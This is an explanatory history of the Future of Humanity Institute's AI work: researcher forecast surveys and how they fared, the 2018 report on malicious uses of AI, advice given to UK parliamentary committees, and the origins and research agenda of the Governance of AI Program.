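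Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers might forecast badly. In a long study of political predictions, experts did worse than simple extrapolation from past trends. Grace and colleagues hoped for better for two reasons. Progress in many technologies is fairly regular over long periods, and averaging many people's guesses usually removes some of their errors, though not those that most of them share.

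### How the forecast moved

A survey in late 2019 produced much the same forecast as the first. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers then predicted a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Among the few who had also answered in 2016, the forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the FHI survey in 2022 and 2023, with many of the same questions:

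| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| 50% date for HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% date for full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wanted more priority for safety research | 48% | 68% | 70% |

The forecast date for HLMI barely moved during six years of steady progress in AI, then came 13 years closer in about 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The wider range of conferences surveyed in 2023 doesn't explain the change, because respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. ChatGPT's release seems a more likely cause. Whatever the cause, a forecast that can change this much in little over a year is a weak basis for planning decades ahead.

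The old problems persisted in 2023. People who gave probabilities still put HLMI 34 years away, while people who gave years put it 17 years away. Graduates of Asian universities still expected it sooner than graduates of North American ones. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that the most prominent researchers were again less likely to take part, with those who had more than 1,000 citations only 69% as likely to do so as invited researchers in general. However, fewer than 8% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, which counts against the suspicion that people with a cause dominated the responses.

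Respondents' concern about safety grew more steadily than their forecasts changed. By 2023, 54% of them called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, up from 39% in 2016. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% throughout, but the average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

Grace led the survey a fourth time in 2024. Other groups have since asked similar questions more often. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this around 2050 if it happened at all. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, said 2047. The definition covered only mainly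 non-physical work, which should have made the date earlier than for HLMI. But neither date was earlier than the 2047 that researchers had given for HLMI in 2023, despite another two and a half years of rapid progress.

### The forecasts that time has tested

Grace and colleagues also asked in 2016 about 32 narrower tasks, partly so that people could later check how well the researchers had done. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it within a year. Between 24 and 52 people considered each one. By December 2026 several of the forecasts had met a clear test:

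| Task | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Outperform professional game testers at all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 passed the usual human benchmark on all 57 standard test games in 2020 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex was writing short Python programs in 2021 |
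| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes shop's staff | 2022 | Robots were still much slower in 2022 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems in 2025; the best human score was 90 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | AI systems had proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades |

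The researchers' forecasts for games were fairly accurate, though progress came a little sooner than they expected. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, three years before the forecast date, but it used data from the game's software, and the forecast was for a program that played from video of the screen. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, so the Go question was about when a program could beat the best players after playing only as many games as they had, perhaps 50,000 instead of AlphaGo's hundred million. The researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by about 2034.

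The forecasts failed most badly on mathematics. Respondents who gave probabilities saw a 5% chance that either mathematical task would be feasible within ten years. One such surprise would prove little, since events correctly given a 5% chance still happen one time in twenty, but the researchers had placed both tasks decades away. The theorem-proving task also included choosing which theorems to prove, and it is less clear that AI systems do this well. The forecast was still wrong, because settling a famous conjecture is much harder than proving an ordinary publishable theorem.

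The researchers probably judged a task's difficulty by how few people can do it. Research mathematics is rare and prestigious, so they put it almost as far off as HLMI. But a computer can check a formal proof, which lets a system practise on problems without a person marking its work. Folding a shirt is easy for people, but a robot has to practise slowly on real cloth or in an imperfect simulation. AI researchers were still making the same mistake in October 2023, when a survey by Grace and colleagues found that they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems. The following July, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

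In programming, AI has gone far beyond the task in the 2016 survey. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert needs to do them. In spring 2026, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected this figure to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before that survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

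Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a group that did better. Many of them were junior AI professionals, and their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Predicting test results one year ahead doesn't mean they are right about HLMI, but it is a reason to give their view more weight than the surveys of conference authors would suggest.

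The 2061 date for HLMI could still be right despite the successes in mathematics and programming, because the definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, including folding laundry. But the successes suggest that the date was too late for the kind of machine that concerned Bostrom. A system that could do AI research better than people might start the rapid improvement he described before any robot could fold a shirt as fast as a shop assistant. In 2016, the researchers from each of the three main regions thought it would take at least 80 years to reach an even chance of automating their own job.

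## How did FHI take up malicious use and advise governments?

In February 2017 FHI turned to a nearer danger than its other work addressed, people who use AI to do harm on purpose. Its survey was largely about machines that researchers expected decades later, and its technical papers were mostly about agents that do harm unintentionally. By February 2017 governments had also begun to ask FHI for advice on AI.

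### Two days in Oxford

Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired a workshop on "Bad Actors and Artificial Intelligence" in Oxford on 19 and 20 February. Their institutes organised it with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), the resulting report, lists 36 participants, eight of them affiliated with FHI. Others came from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft Research, several universities, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (an online civil liberties group) and the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank). Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, attended for OpenAI. Judging by their affiliations, none of the listed participants worked for a government, a police force or an army.

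The participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. On the first day, specialists gave talks on computer security, AI and robotics, and small groups then discussed possible attacks and defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and achievable. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who attended.

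The finished report came out in February 2018. It had 100 pages and 26 authors from 14 institutions (Cussins, 2018, *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*). Sixteen of the authors are on the list of participants. The others included two employees of the security company Endgame who, unlike FHI, had experience of real attacks. FLI paid for part of the work.

### What AI changes for an attacker

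Brundage and colleagues cited FHI's survey on when machines might match people at everything, but considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They left out accidents, mass unemployment and races between developers, which they thought important but separate. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the authors, said that hype about AI had outstripped fact for decades but no longer did.

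Their argument starts from a few properties of AI systems. A trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and its owner can run many copies. It may do some tasks better than anyone can. Other people can often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. AI is also dual-use, meaning that people can use the same technology for good or harm. A drone that delivers parcels, for example, is not very different from one that delivers explosives.

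They derived three changes from these properties. First, existing threats grow, because more people can carry out attacks, more often and against more targets. Their main example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster studies a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. Suppose a fraudster can spend the same time either sending a million identical e-mails that fool one reader in 100,000 or writing 100 personal ones that fool one in ten. Either approach fools ten people. If software could write a million personal e-mails that worked as well, they would fool 100,000 people.

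The second change is that AI makes new kinds of attack possible. Few people can imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, and no team of people could steer every drone in a large swarm, but software might do both. Defenders who adopt AI also take on its weaknesses. Someone could alter a stop sign so that drivers still recognise it but a self-driving car doesn't. If many cars run the same system, they could all fail in the same way.

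Third, Brundage and colleagues expected the typical attack to become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit faults in AI systems. An assassin who sends an autonomous weapon doesn't have to be at the scene or look at the victim, which may make the killing easier to contemplate as well as harder to trace.

They then applied this reasoning to three kinds of security:

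| Kind of security | Example of a threat | Defences in 2018 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Software that writes personal messages to trick people into giving up passwords | Spam filters and malware detection | Even security experts fall for well-targeted messages |
| Physical | Terrorists who adapt commercial drones to carry explosives | No-fly zones built into drones, nets, and controls on explosives | Airports can afford protection, but most crowded places can't |
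| Political | Forged videos of politicians, and automated analysis of surveillance data | Tools that detect forgeries, and websites that remove them | Forgeries were getting better quickly, and these tools don't restrain a government that spies on its own people |

Forged video can spread lies, and it also helps guilty people deny real recordings, because others know that a recording may be fake. In late 2017, while "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" was being written, "deepfakes", videos in which software has swapped one person's face for another's, began to spread on Reddit. Reddit and other sites then cracked down on them. The paper said the crackdown had probably slowed the spread among less skilled users and was a sign of how much depends on the companies that run such sites.

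AI mainly lowers the cost of surveillance for authoritarian governments. Many can already collect data on most of their citizens but can't afford to hire enough people to study it. AI could pick out the likely leaders of an opposition movement, or the few minutes of video that an officer needs to watch.

Brundage and colleagues declined to predict whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run. They expected governments and large companies to get good defences first, because those organisations have the most to lose and can afford them. Small firms, poor countries and individuals would depend on large technology companies for protection, which would give those companies more data and power. They also thought protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking.

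### Should researchers publish less?

The report has four main recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and avoid measures that hold back research unless the benefits justify it.
2. AI researchers should consider how others might misuse their work when they decide what to study, and warn the people affected if they foresee harm.
3. The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of dual-use technology. One such method is "red teaming", in which an organisation asks experts to attack its own systems so that it can find the weaknesses first.
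4. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including businesses that use AI, national security experts and the general public.

The first two respond to a worry that workshop participants raised. If politicians don't understand the technology, they may write bad rules. Researchers who fear this, or fear that talk of misuse will damage their field's reputation and funding, may avoid the subject, which leaves politicians even less informed.

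The most contentious suggestion was that researchers might sometimes delay or withhold results. In computer security, people who find a serious flaw usually tell the software's maker first, so that it can fix the flaw before criminals learn of it. Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should likewise assess the risks before they publish, or share some results only with organisations they trust. A developer could also run a system on its own computers and sell access to it without giving anyone a copy. They gave software that imitates a particular person's voice as an example of a result that might be too risky to publish in full. Bostrom had worried mainly about openness close to the arrival of superintelligence, but this suggestion applied to research already under way.

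The authors noted several drawbacks to withholding research. It slows people with good intentions, including those who work on defences. A company may claim to be protecting the public when it wants to keep an advantage over its competitors. A determined government can steal the code anyway. They also warned against copying the export controls that governments once placed on encryption software, which, like AI, is code that runs on ordinary computers and has many legitimate uses.

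They argued that secrecy should go no further than the danger requires, and that anyone who withholds results should publicly explain why. They thought secrecy combined with better security could reduce the risk from less capable attackers, but didn't expect it to stop a well-funded spy agency. This position is sensible, though it leaves somebody else to make the difficult decision about which results are too dangerous to publish.

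A critic could also complain that most of the recommendations were for more discussion and research. The authors said this was deliberate, since they wanted to draw attention to areas worth studying rather than make detailed proposals that might fail. Some of their ideas were quite specific, such as a chip that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model off it without first deleting the original. But they presented even these as open questions, and said they still disagreed with one another about a good deal. Three years after SAIRC won its funding, FHI and its partners had a much better description of the problem but few policies that a minister could adopt.

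Selling access to powerful models without handing over a copy has since become common. But Hedlin reported a small gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models in 2026, which supports the authors' expectation that capable systems would spread quickly. Attackers therefore have better tools, though this doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders have gained more.

### An afternoon with the Commons science committee

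FHI's best-documented influence on a government body came a year before the workshop. In March 2016 the House of Commons science and technology committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI. The committee had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, and the government could not produce one.

Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 24 May 2016 (*Oral evidence*, 2016). He was first asked how close general-purpose machines were. He replied that experts in several surveys gave, on average, a 50% chance of such machines by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. He added that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it. The chair then told the next witness that "the potential for artificial general intelligence in the 2020s is 10%", without mentioning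 the experts' possible optimism.

He advised the MPs to check that any rules they made for current systems would still work if the systems became far more capable, and to leave the long-term questions open for now. He also wanted more research on how to understand what a learning system is doing. He said it would be too early for such work on most technologies, because researchers learn more once they have something to test, but he thought AI was an exception because it might change society so much. When asked about weapons, he suggested that letting machines decide to kill might be a natural place to draw the line, but said he wasn't sure.

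The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, in October 2016. The report cited Cotton-Barratt on the need to understand how machines reach decisions, on the privacy of medical records and on who should help to write the rules. It also called the UK "world-leading when it comes to considering the implications of AI", which was close to what he had told the committee about a small field in which his own institute was one of the main members.

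The same document described FHI's technical work less accurately. The committee wrote that DeepMind and Oxford academics were developing a "kill switch", code that would "ensure" people could safely interrupt an AI system. This was Orseau and Armstrong's work, but the committee relied on a BBC news story and repeated the exaggeration in the press coverage.

The committee's main recommendation on ethics was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would set out principles for developing and using AI and advise the government on regulation. FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project had jointly proposed a "Warnock-style" commission, named after the philosopher Mary Warnock, who led an inquiry into fertility treatment in the 1980s. The committee cited their proposal in the pages before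 its recommendation.

But FHI was far from alone in asking for such a body. The committee received 67 written submissions, and another group, Future Advocacy, also pointed to Warnock. The computer scientist Nick Jennings praised her commission to the MPs on the same day Cotton-Barratt spoke. The innovation charity Nesta had already called for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February, with powers like those of a former royal commission on pollution. That royal commission was permanent, so the committee's plan looks at least as much like Nesta's proposal as FHI's. FHI probably strengthened the case, but the committee might well have recommended a commission without it.

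### What happened to the commission?

The government's response came out on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. The Future of Humanity Institute wrote in its annual review that the government had announced that it intended to create the commission. The Royal Society (2017) sounded more guarded the next day, welcoming a "signal" that ministers would draw on expertise to find the best principles and regulation.

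The commission doesn't seem to have been created. In 2018 the government responded to a separate House of Lords report on AI. WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* refers to three official bodies: an Office for Artificial Intelligence, a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and an AI Council. The Centre was probably the closest to what the MPs had proposed, but nothing links its creation to FHI's evidence. FHI can therefore fairly claim only to have contributed to the MPs' recommendation.

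### Meetings, submissions and memberships

FHI's other dealings with governments on AI had less documented effect. Bostrom spoke about international security and the emergence of AI at the United Nations on 7 October 2015, during the 70th General Assembly. Sandberg mentions the invitation as a sign of FHI's growing role in policy but doesn't connect it to any decision. Contact with the UN continued the following year, when its crime and justice research institute sent guests to FHI.

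In 2016 FHI also answered a request for information on the future of AI from the White House, which was holding workshops on the subject. Niel Bowerman of FHI gave evidence on the ethics of AI to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, which was drafting recommendations on robots and the law, and Brundage met officials at the European Commission in Brussels. FHI reported this work as engagement and did not name any change that resulted from it.

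The same review lists many other contacts. Visitors came from the office of Singapore's prime minister, Japan's trade ministry and the French parliament. FHI's staff took part in consultations with the British prime minister's office, the US Department of Defense and two research agencies that serve American defence and intelligence. President Obama discussed Bostrom's work in an interview with *Wired*. The list shows that officials thought FHI worth hearing, but not whether they did anything differently afterwards. Governments rarely publish what they take from private advice.

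FHI remained in contact with the British Parliament in 2017. Allan Dafoe and Brundage wrote its submission to the Lords committee on AI, and on 11 September Brundage spoke to a group of MPs and peers interested in AI. FHI also said that Finland's president had followed its advice and raised the need for international work on biological risks at the UN General Assembly.

FHI also joined the Partnership on AI in 2017. Large technology companies had founded this non-profit the year before to discuss good practice with one another and with outside groups. Brundage and colleagues praised it as a place where technical experts had made a substantial contribution. Membership gave FHI a regular way to raise its concerns with the companies building AI, but didn't oblige them to act.

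## How did the strategy work become the Governance of AI Program?

When Dafoe and Brundage wrote to the House of Lords in 2017, FHI's strategy researchers were still a loose team of staff, visitors and volunteers. By the end of the year the team had a name, the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), along with two directors and a draft research plan. According to Sandberg, GovAI later grew into FHI's largest team.

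### From a volunteer group to a programme

Carrick Flynn came to FHI with a law degree from Yale and volunteered for the most junior office work. In 2016 he and Dafoe, who was still at Yale, set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group to help researchers and political actors choose the best strategy for developing AI. By FHI's count, the group had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers, which made it nominally larger than FHI itself, though most of them were unpaid.

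Dafoe studied the causes of peace, and how concern for reputation and honour can lead countries into war. He was probably the international relations specialist FHI was recruiting from an American university in early 2017. He was already an FHI research associate, and his sabbatical that year let him work on AI with the group in Oxford.

Others joined him. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that by the autumn Ben Garfinkel was looking for lessons in earlier cases of international governance. Baobao Zhang, a Yale doctoral student who had worked on FHI's survey of AI researchers, was asking the public about regulating AI. Jade Leung had just started an Oxford doctorate and was studying how to design global institutions for advanced AI. An intern, Tamay Besiroglu, was modelling races between developers.

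The Future of Humanity Institute (2018) announced the Governance of AI Program (GovAI) in its update for the last quarter of 2017, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. They planned to follow how people were already using AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but to concentrate on more advanced systems. Within months they called it a centre instead of a programme.

FLI traced the programme to SAIRC, but GovAI lists the Yale group and the 2017 programme as its predecessors, not SAIRC. Both accounts are partly right. SAIRC brought money and a research topic to Oxford, and several of the people came from Flynn and Dafoe's group.

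### Why a safe design would not be enough

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), the programme's research agenda, argued that beneficial AI depends both on how engineers build it and on whether the people who build and use it have the time and incentives to be careful.

In a 2017 talk in Boston, Dafoe described a conjecture that the control problem isn't very hard for developers who have time to test the finished system thoroughly, as a drug company tests a medicine. Without enough time, it might be almost impossible. In slides for a later talk, he put the time needed at two years. A developer with a shorter lead would face the choice Bostrom had described between finishing its safety work and staying ahead.

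A questioner thought the conjecture too optimistic because people have argued for thousands of years about what a good life is. Dafoe replied that the conjecture was only about whether one person who knows what they want could build a machine to pursue it. He treated the question of how everyone else could agree on what to build as a separate problem.

In the 2018 agenda, Dafoe listed four ways in which advanced AI might cause a catastrophe:

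- **Totalitarianism.** Lie detection, constant surveillance and autonomous weapons could make a dictatorship very hard to overthrow.
- **War between great powers.** AI might give a large advantage to whoever attacks first, or make a crisis escalate faster than people could manage.
- **Misaligned systems.** Developers might build superhuman machines whose goals conflict with human values.
- **Erosion of values.** Competitors might keep giving up what they care about in order to stay powerful enough to compete.

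Solving the control problem would deal only with misaligned systems. It might even make totalitarianism easier, because weapons that reliably obeyed their owner would not refuse orders to fire on citizens. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast interview, Dafoe pointed out that many authoritarian governments had fallen because soldiers refused to fire on their fellow citizens.

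He thought some of these dangers could come from the AI of 2018 without further scientific advances. Nuclear powers hide missiles on submarines so they can retaliate even after a surprise attack. If better sensors and image analysis revealed where most submarines were, a rival might hope to destroy them first, and each side would have less time to decide whether an attack had begun.

Dafoe explained his interest in extreme cases with an example from his own field. Most wars kill relatively few people, but the two world wars account for most of the deaths, so someone who wants to save lives should study the rare, enormous wars. He then applied the same reasoning to extinction. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, there would be about 10,000 trillion future lives. On those figures, reducing the chance of extinction by one part in ten trillion would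 save a thousand lives on average.

Dafoe told his audience not to take the numbers too seriously. The calculation also assumes that the research reduces the risk. A paper that convinced a general of AI's military value could increase the risk, and an effect that small would be impossible to detect whether it was good or bad. His argument about dictatorships and submarines is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how much anyone values people who may live in a billion years.

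### A plan in three parts

The agenda opens with a scenario, set one year in the future, in which a leading laboratory concludes that a big push of six to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion or AI research. Its staff don't know which ability will come first, how hard it will be to make the system safe, or how to use it for everyone's benefit. Dafoe defined the governance problem as preparing for this moment and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

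He divided the research into three parts. The questions below paraphrase the abstract of a talk that Dafoe gave at Stanford in January 2018, and the projects come from the slides that Dafoe showed to machine-learning researchers the month before:

| Part | Sample question | Sample project |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | What might AI be able to do, and how fast is it improving? | Measure what goes into AI research and how much progress results |
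| AI politics | Who are the main actors, and how can they avoid an arms race? | Study how governments dealt with nuclear power, cryptography and the space race |
| AI governance, which the August 2018 agenda renamed "ideal governance" | If countries can cooperate, what should they build together? | Design an international body to govern AI |

In a 2017 draft, Dafoe compared the work to building a city. The technical landscape corresponds to the price and strength of steel, politics to what developers, residents and businesses each want and how they might obstruct one another, and governance to the master plan. The draft also had a fourth part, policy, which meant working out the measures to carry out. Later versions have no separate part for policy.

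The parts depend on one another. Whether a treaty could work is a political question, but the answer depends on the technical question of what an inspector could usefully look for. Dafoe's comparison with nuclear weapons illustrates this. After the Second World War, American officials proposed international control of the steps in processing nuclear material that a country would be unlikely to take unless it was considering a bomb, so inspectors would have known which sites to watch. Dafoe knew of no equivalent for AI, because people can often move a system from a harmless task to a dangerous one. The expected economic gains from AI are also much larger than those from nuclear energy were, so countries would be less willing to hold back.

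Governments' beliefs about an AI race can also matter as much as the facts. Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will rule the world" drew attention from newspapers and national security experts. Dafoe noted that Putin had been speaking off the cuff to Russian students about their science projects, and had added that Russia would share its AI with the world. But a government that read only the headline might conclude that Russia had joined a race. Dafoe therefore wanted researchers to be careful about using the phrase "arms race".

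Dafoe had least to offer on ideal governance. When someone in Boston asked what a board for governing AI might look like, he said he had no prescription and instead described a trade-off. The United Nations General Assembly has legitimacy because every country gets a vote, but an institution also needs the support of those with the power to carry out its decisions. He suggested that any organisation developing very powerful AI should have a constitution that commits it to the common good, enough openness for outsiders to check that it complies, and a peaceful way to replace its leaders. These are sensible requirements for almost any public body, but they don't specify who would write the constitution.

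The 2018 agenda has the same imbalance. It gives about nineteen pages to the technical landscape and fourteen to politics, but only four to ideal governance, although Dafoe thought good institutions could greatly reduce all four risks and perhaps eliminate them. This is hard to reconcile with his other views. One possibility on his slides was that building safe AI is nearly impossible, like landing on the Moon without a test launch. In that case, the right institutions would have to stop developers from building advanced AI, but Dafoe had told his Boston audience that stopping AI progress was politically infeasible.

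Dafoe warned readers that the plan was neither complete nor authoritative and did not specify which question to work on first.

### Could the field use more people?

Flynn and Brundage gave different advice to people who wanted to help. In September 2017 Flynn, who had been FHI's main recruiter for more than a year, argued that most of them could not yet contribute directly, however talented they were, because a few very hard questions were holding everyone up. EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* credits him with coining that term for the kind of work these questions needed, in areas where the "core concepts, questions, and methodologies are under-defined".

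Garfinkel gave the example of asking how AI might plausibly develop and which policies would suit each possibility. A policy that works well if AI improves gradually, like industrial machinery, may be useless if one laboratory makes a sudden leap. But researchers with different views of the future struggled even to explain them to one another, because terms such as "general intelligence" were so vague.

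Flynn thought very few people could sort out questions like this. He had tried and failed, and he didn't know how to recognise the talent in advance, though he considered Bostrom an outstanding example. Until such people made progress, he wanted most work on specific policies to wait, since a wrong start can be hard to undo. It is easier to begin an arms race than to end one, and a group that has just lobbied for a law will struggle to get the opposite law passed. He thought everyone else should build their skills and find influential jobs, especially in government, so that they could act quickly once the right direction was clear.

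Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which 80,000 Hours published that June, was more encouraging. Its main advice was to "dive in headfirst". Brundage recommended that people with research experience strongly consider working on the open questions straight away, and he listed many of them. One was whether it would help if developers agreed in advance on what counts as a risky use of a powerful system, and on when such a use would be legitimate. He thought the work was urgent because solutions might take a long time to put into practice, people's positions would harden as AI advanced, and nobody could rule out a sudden breakthrough.

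The disagreement between Brundage and Flynn was fairly narrow and concerned how much ordinary research could achieve before somebody had clarified the basic concepts. Some readers of Flynn's draft thought there were already plenty of well-defined questions to answer. Each man had commented on a draft of the other's advice. Brundage, too, thought it would be years before implementing long-term policies became critical, and he warned that careless work could discredit the field or encourage a race. Flynn wanted specialists in Chinese politics, international relations, law and forecasting immediately.

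One reader objected, more practically, that governments would not wait. China had already published a national AI strategy, and Washington think tanks were hiring. If the people most worried about safety held back, others would write the policies, which might be just as hard to reverse.

Dafoe shared some of Flynn's doubts but drew a conclusion closer to Brundage's. He told Wiblin and Harris that researchers were too unsure about the core problems to have everyone work on the most important one. He advised newcomers to learn what others were working on and choose something that suited their knowledge and interests.

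Brundage's advice on research has held up better. In March 2018 GovAI published Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a study of China's national AI strategy and how its capabilities compared with those of other countries. Sandberg credits it with correcting several common misconceptions about competition between China and the United States. Ding didn't have to settle how superintelligence would arrive before doing this work. Flynn has since marked his argument as one he no longer endorses.

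Flynn was right, though, that the field could not yet tell governments much. In 2017 he thought only three recommendations were reasonably safe: fund safety research, commit to using AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, joint research projects between governments. The first three are more aims than policies, and Brundage saw drawbacks in the fourth, since a large new project might leak information and make AI more of a political issue. Leung said the team lacked firm recommendations in 2018 because of the same uncertainty.

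### Leaving Oxford

Money soon stopped being the main constraint. In July 2018 Open Philanthropy agreed to give FHI up to £13,428,434 over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). The three largest beneficiaries were GovAI, FHI's biosecurity research and Owen Cotton-Barratt's training programme for young researchers. Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810 of this by its last update, and the rest depended on FHI's success in hiring.

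That condition became a problem in 2020, when the Faculty of Philosophy began its freeze on hiring and fundraising. Relations had already been difficult. Sandberg recalls that an FHI administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

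GovAI left the university in 2021 and became an independent non-profit. Sandberg, giving FHI's side of the story, says GovAI's staff wanted to escape the Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. GovAI's short history gives the date without a reason. But the timing fits Sandberg's explanation, since a growing group had a strong motive to leave an employer that would not let it hire. FHI stayed in the Faculty and closed three years later.

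Most of the founders have moved on. Dafoe now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI's *Allan Dafoe*, and remains a GovAI affiliate. Flynn, the founding assistant director, went on to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*. Zhang became an associate professor of political science. Garfinkel stayed and now leads GovAI.

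GovAI now mainly studies the threat that general-purpose AI may pose to security, both today and in more extreme forms later. Most of its research concerns how developers can act responsibly, how governments should regulate them, how countries can work together, and who should have access to computing power. GovAI also runs fellowships, and former members have taken policy jobs in governments and at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

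Computing power had no section of its own in the 2018 agenda. It may partly resolve the difficulty Dafoe found in comparing AI with nuclear weapons. An inspector can't tell from an algorithm whether its owner means harm, but the most powerful systems need large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count.
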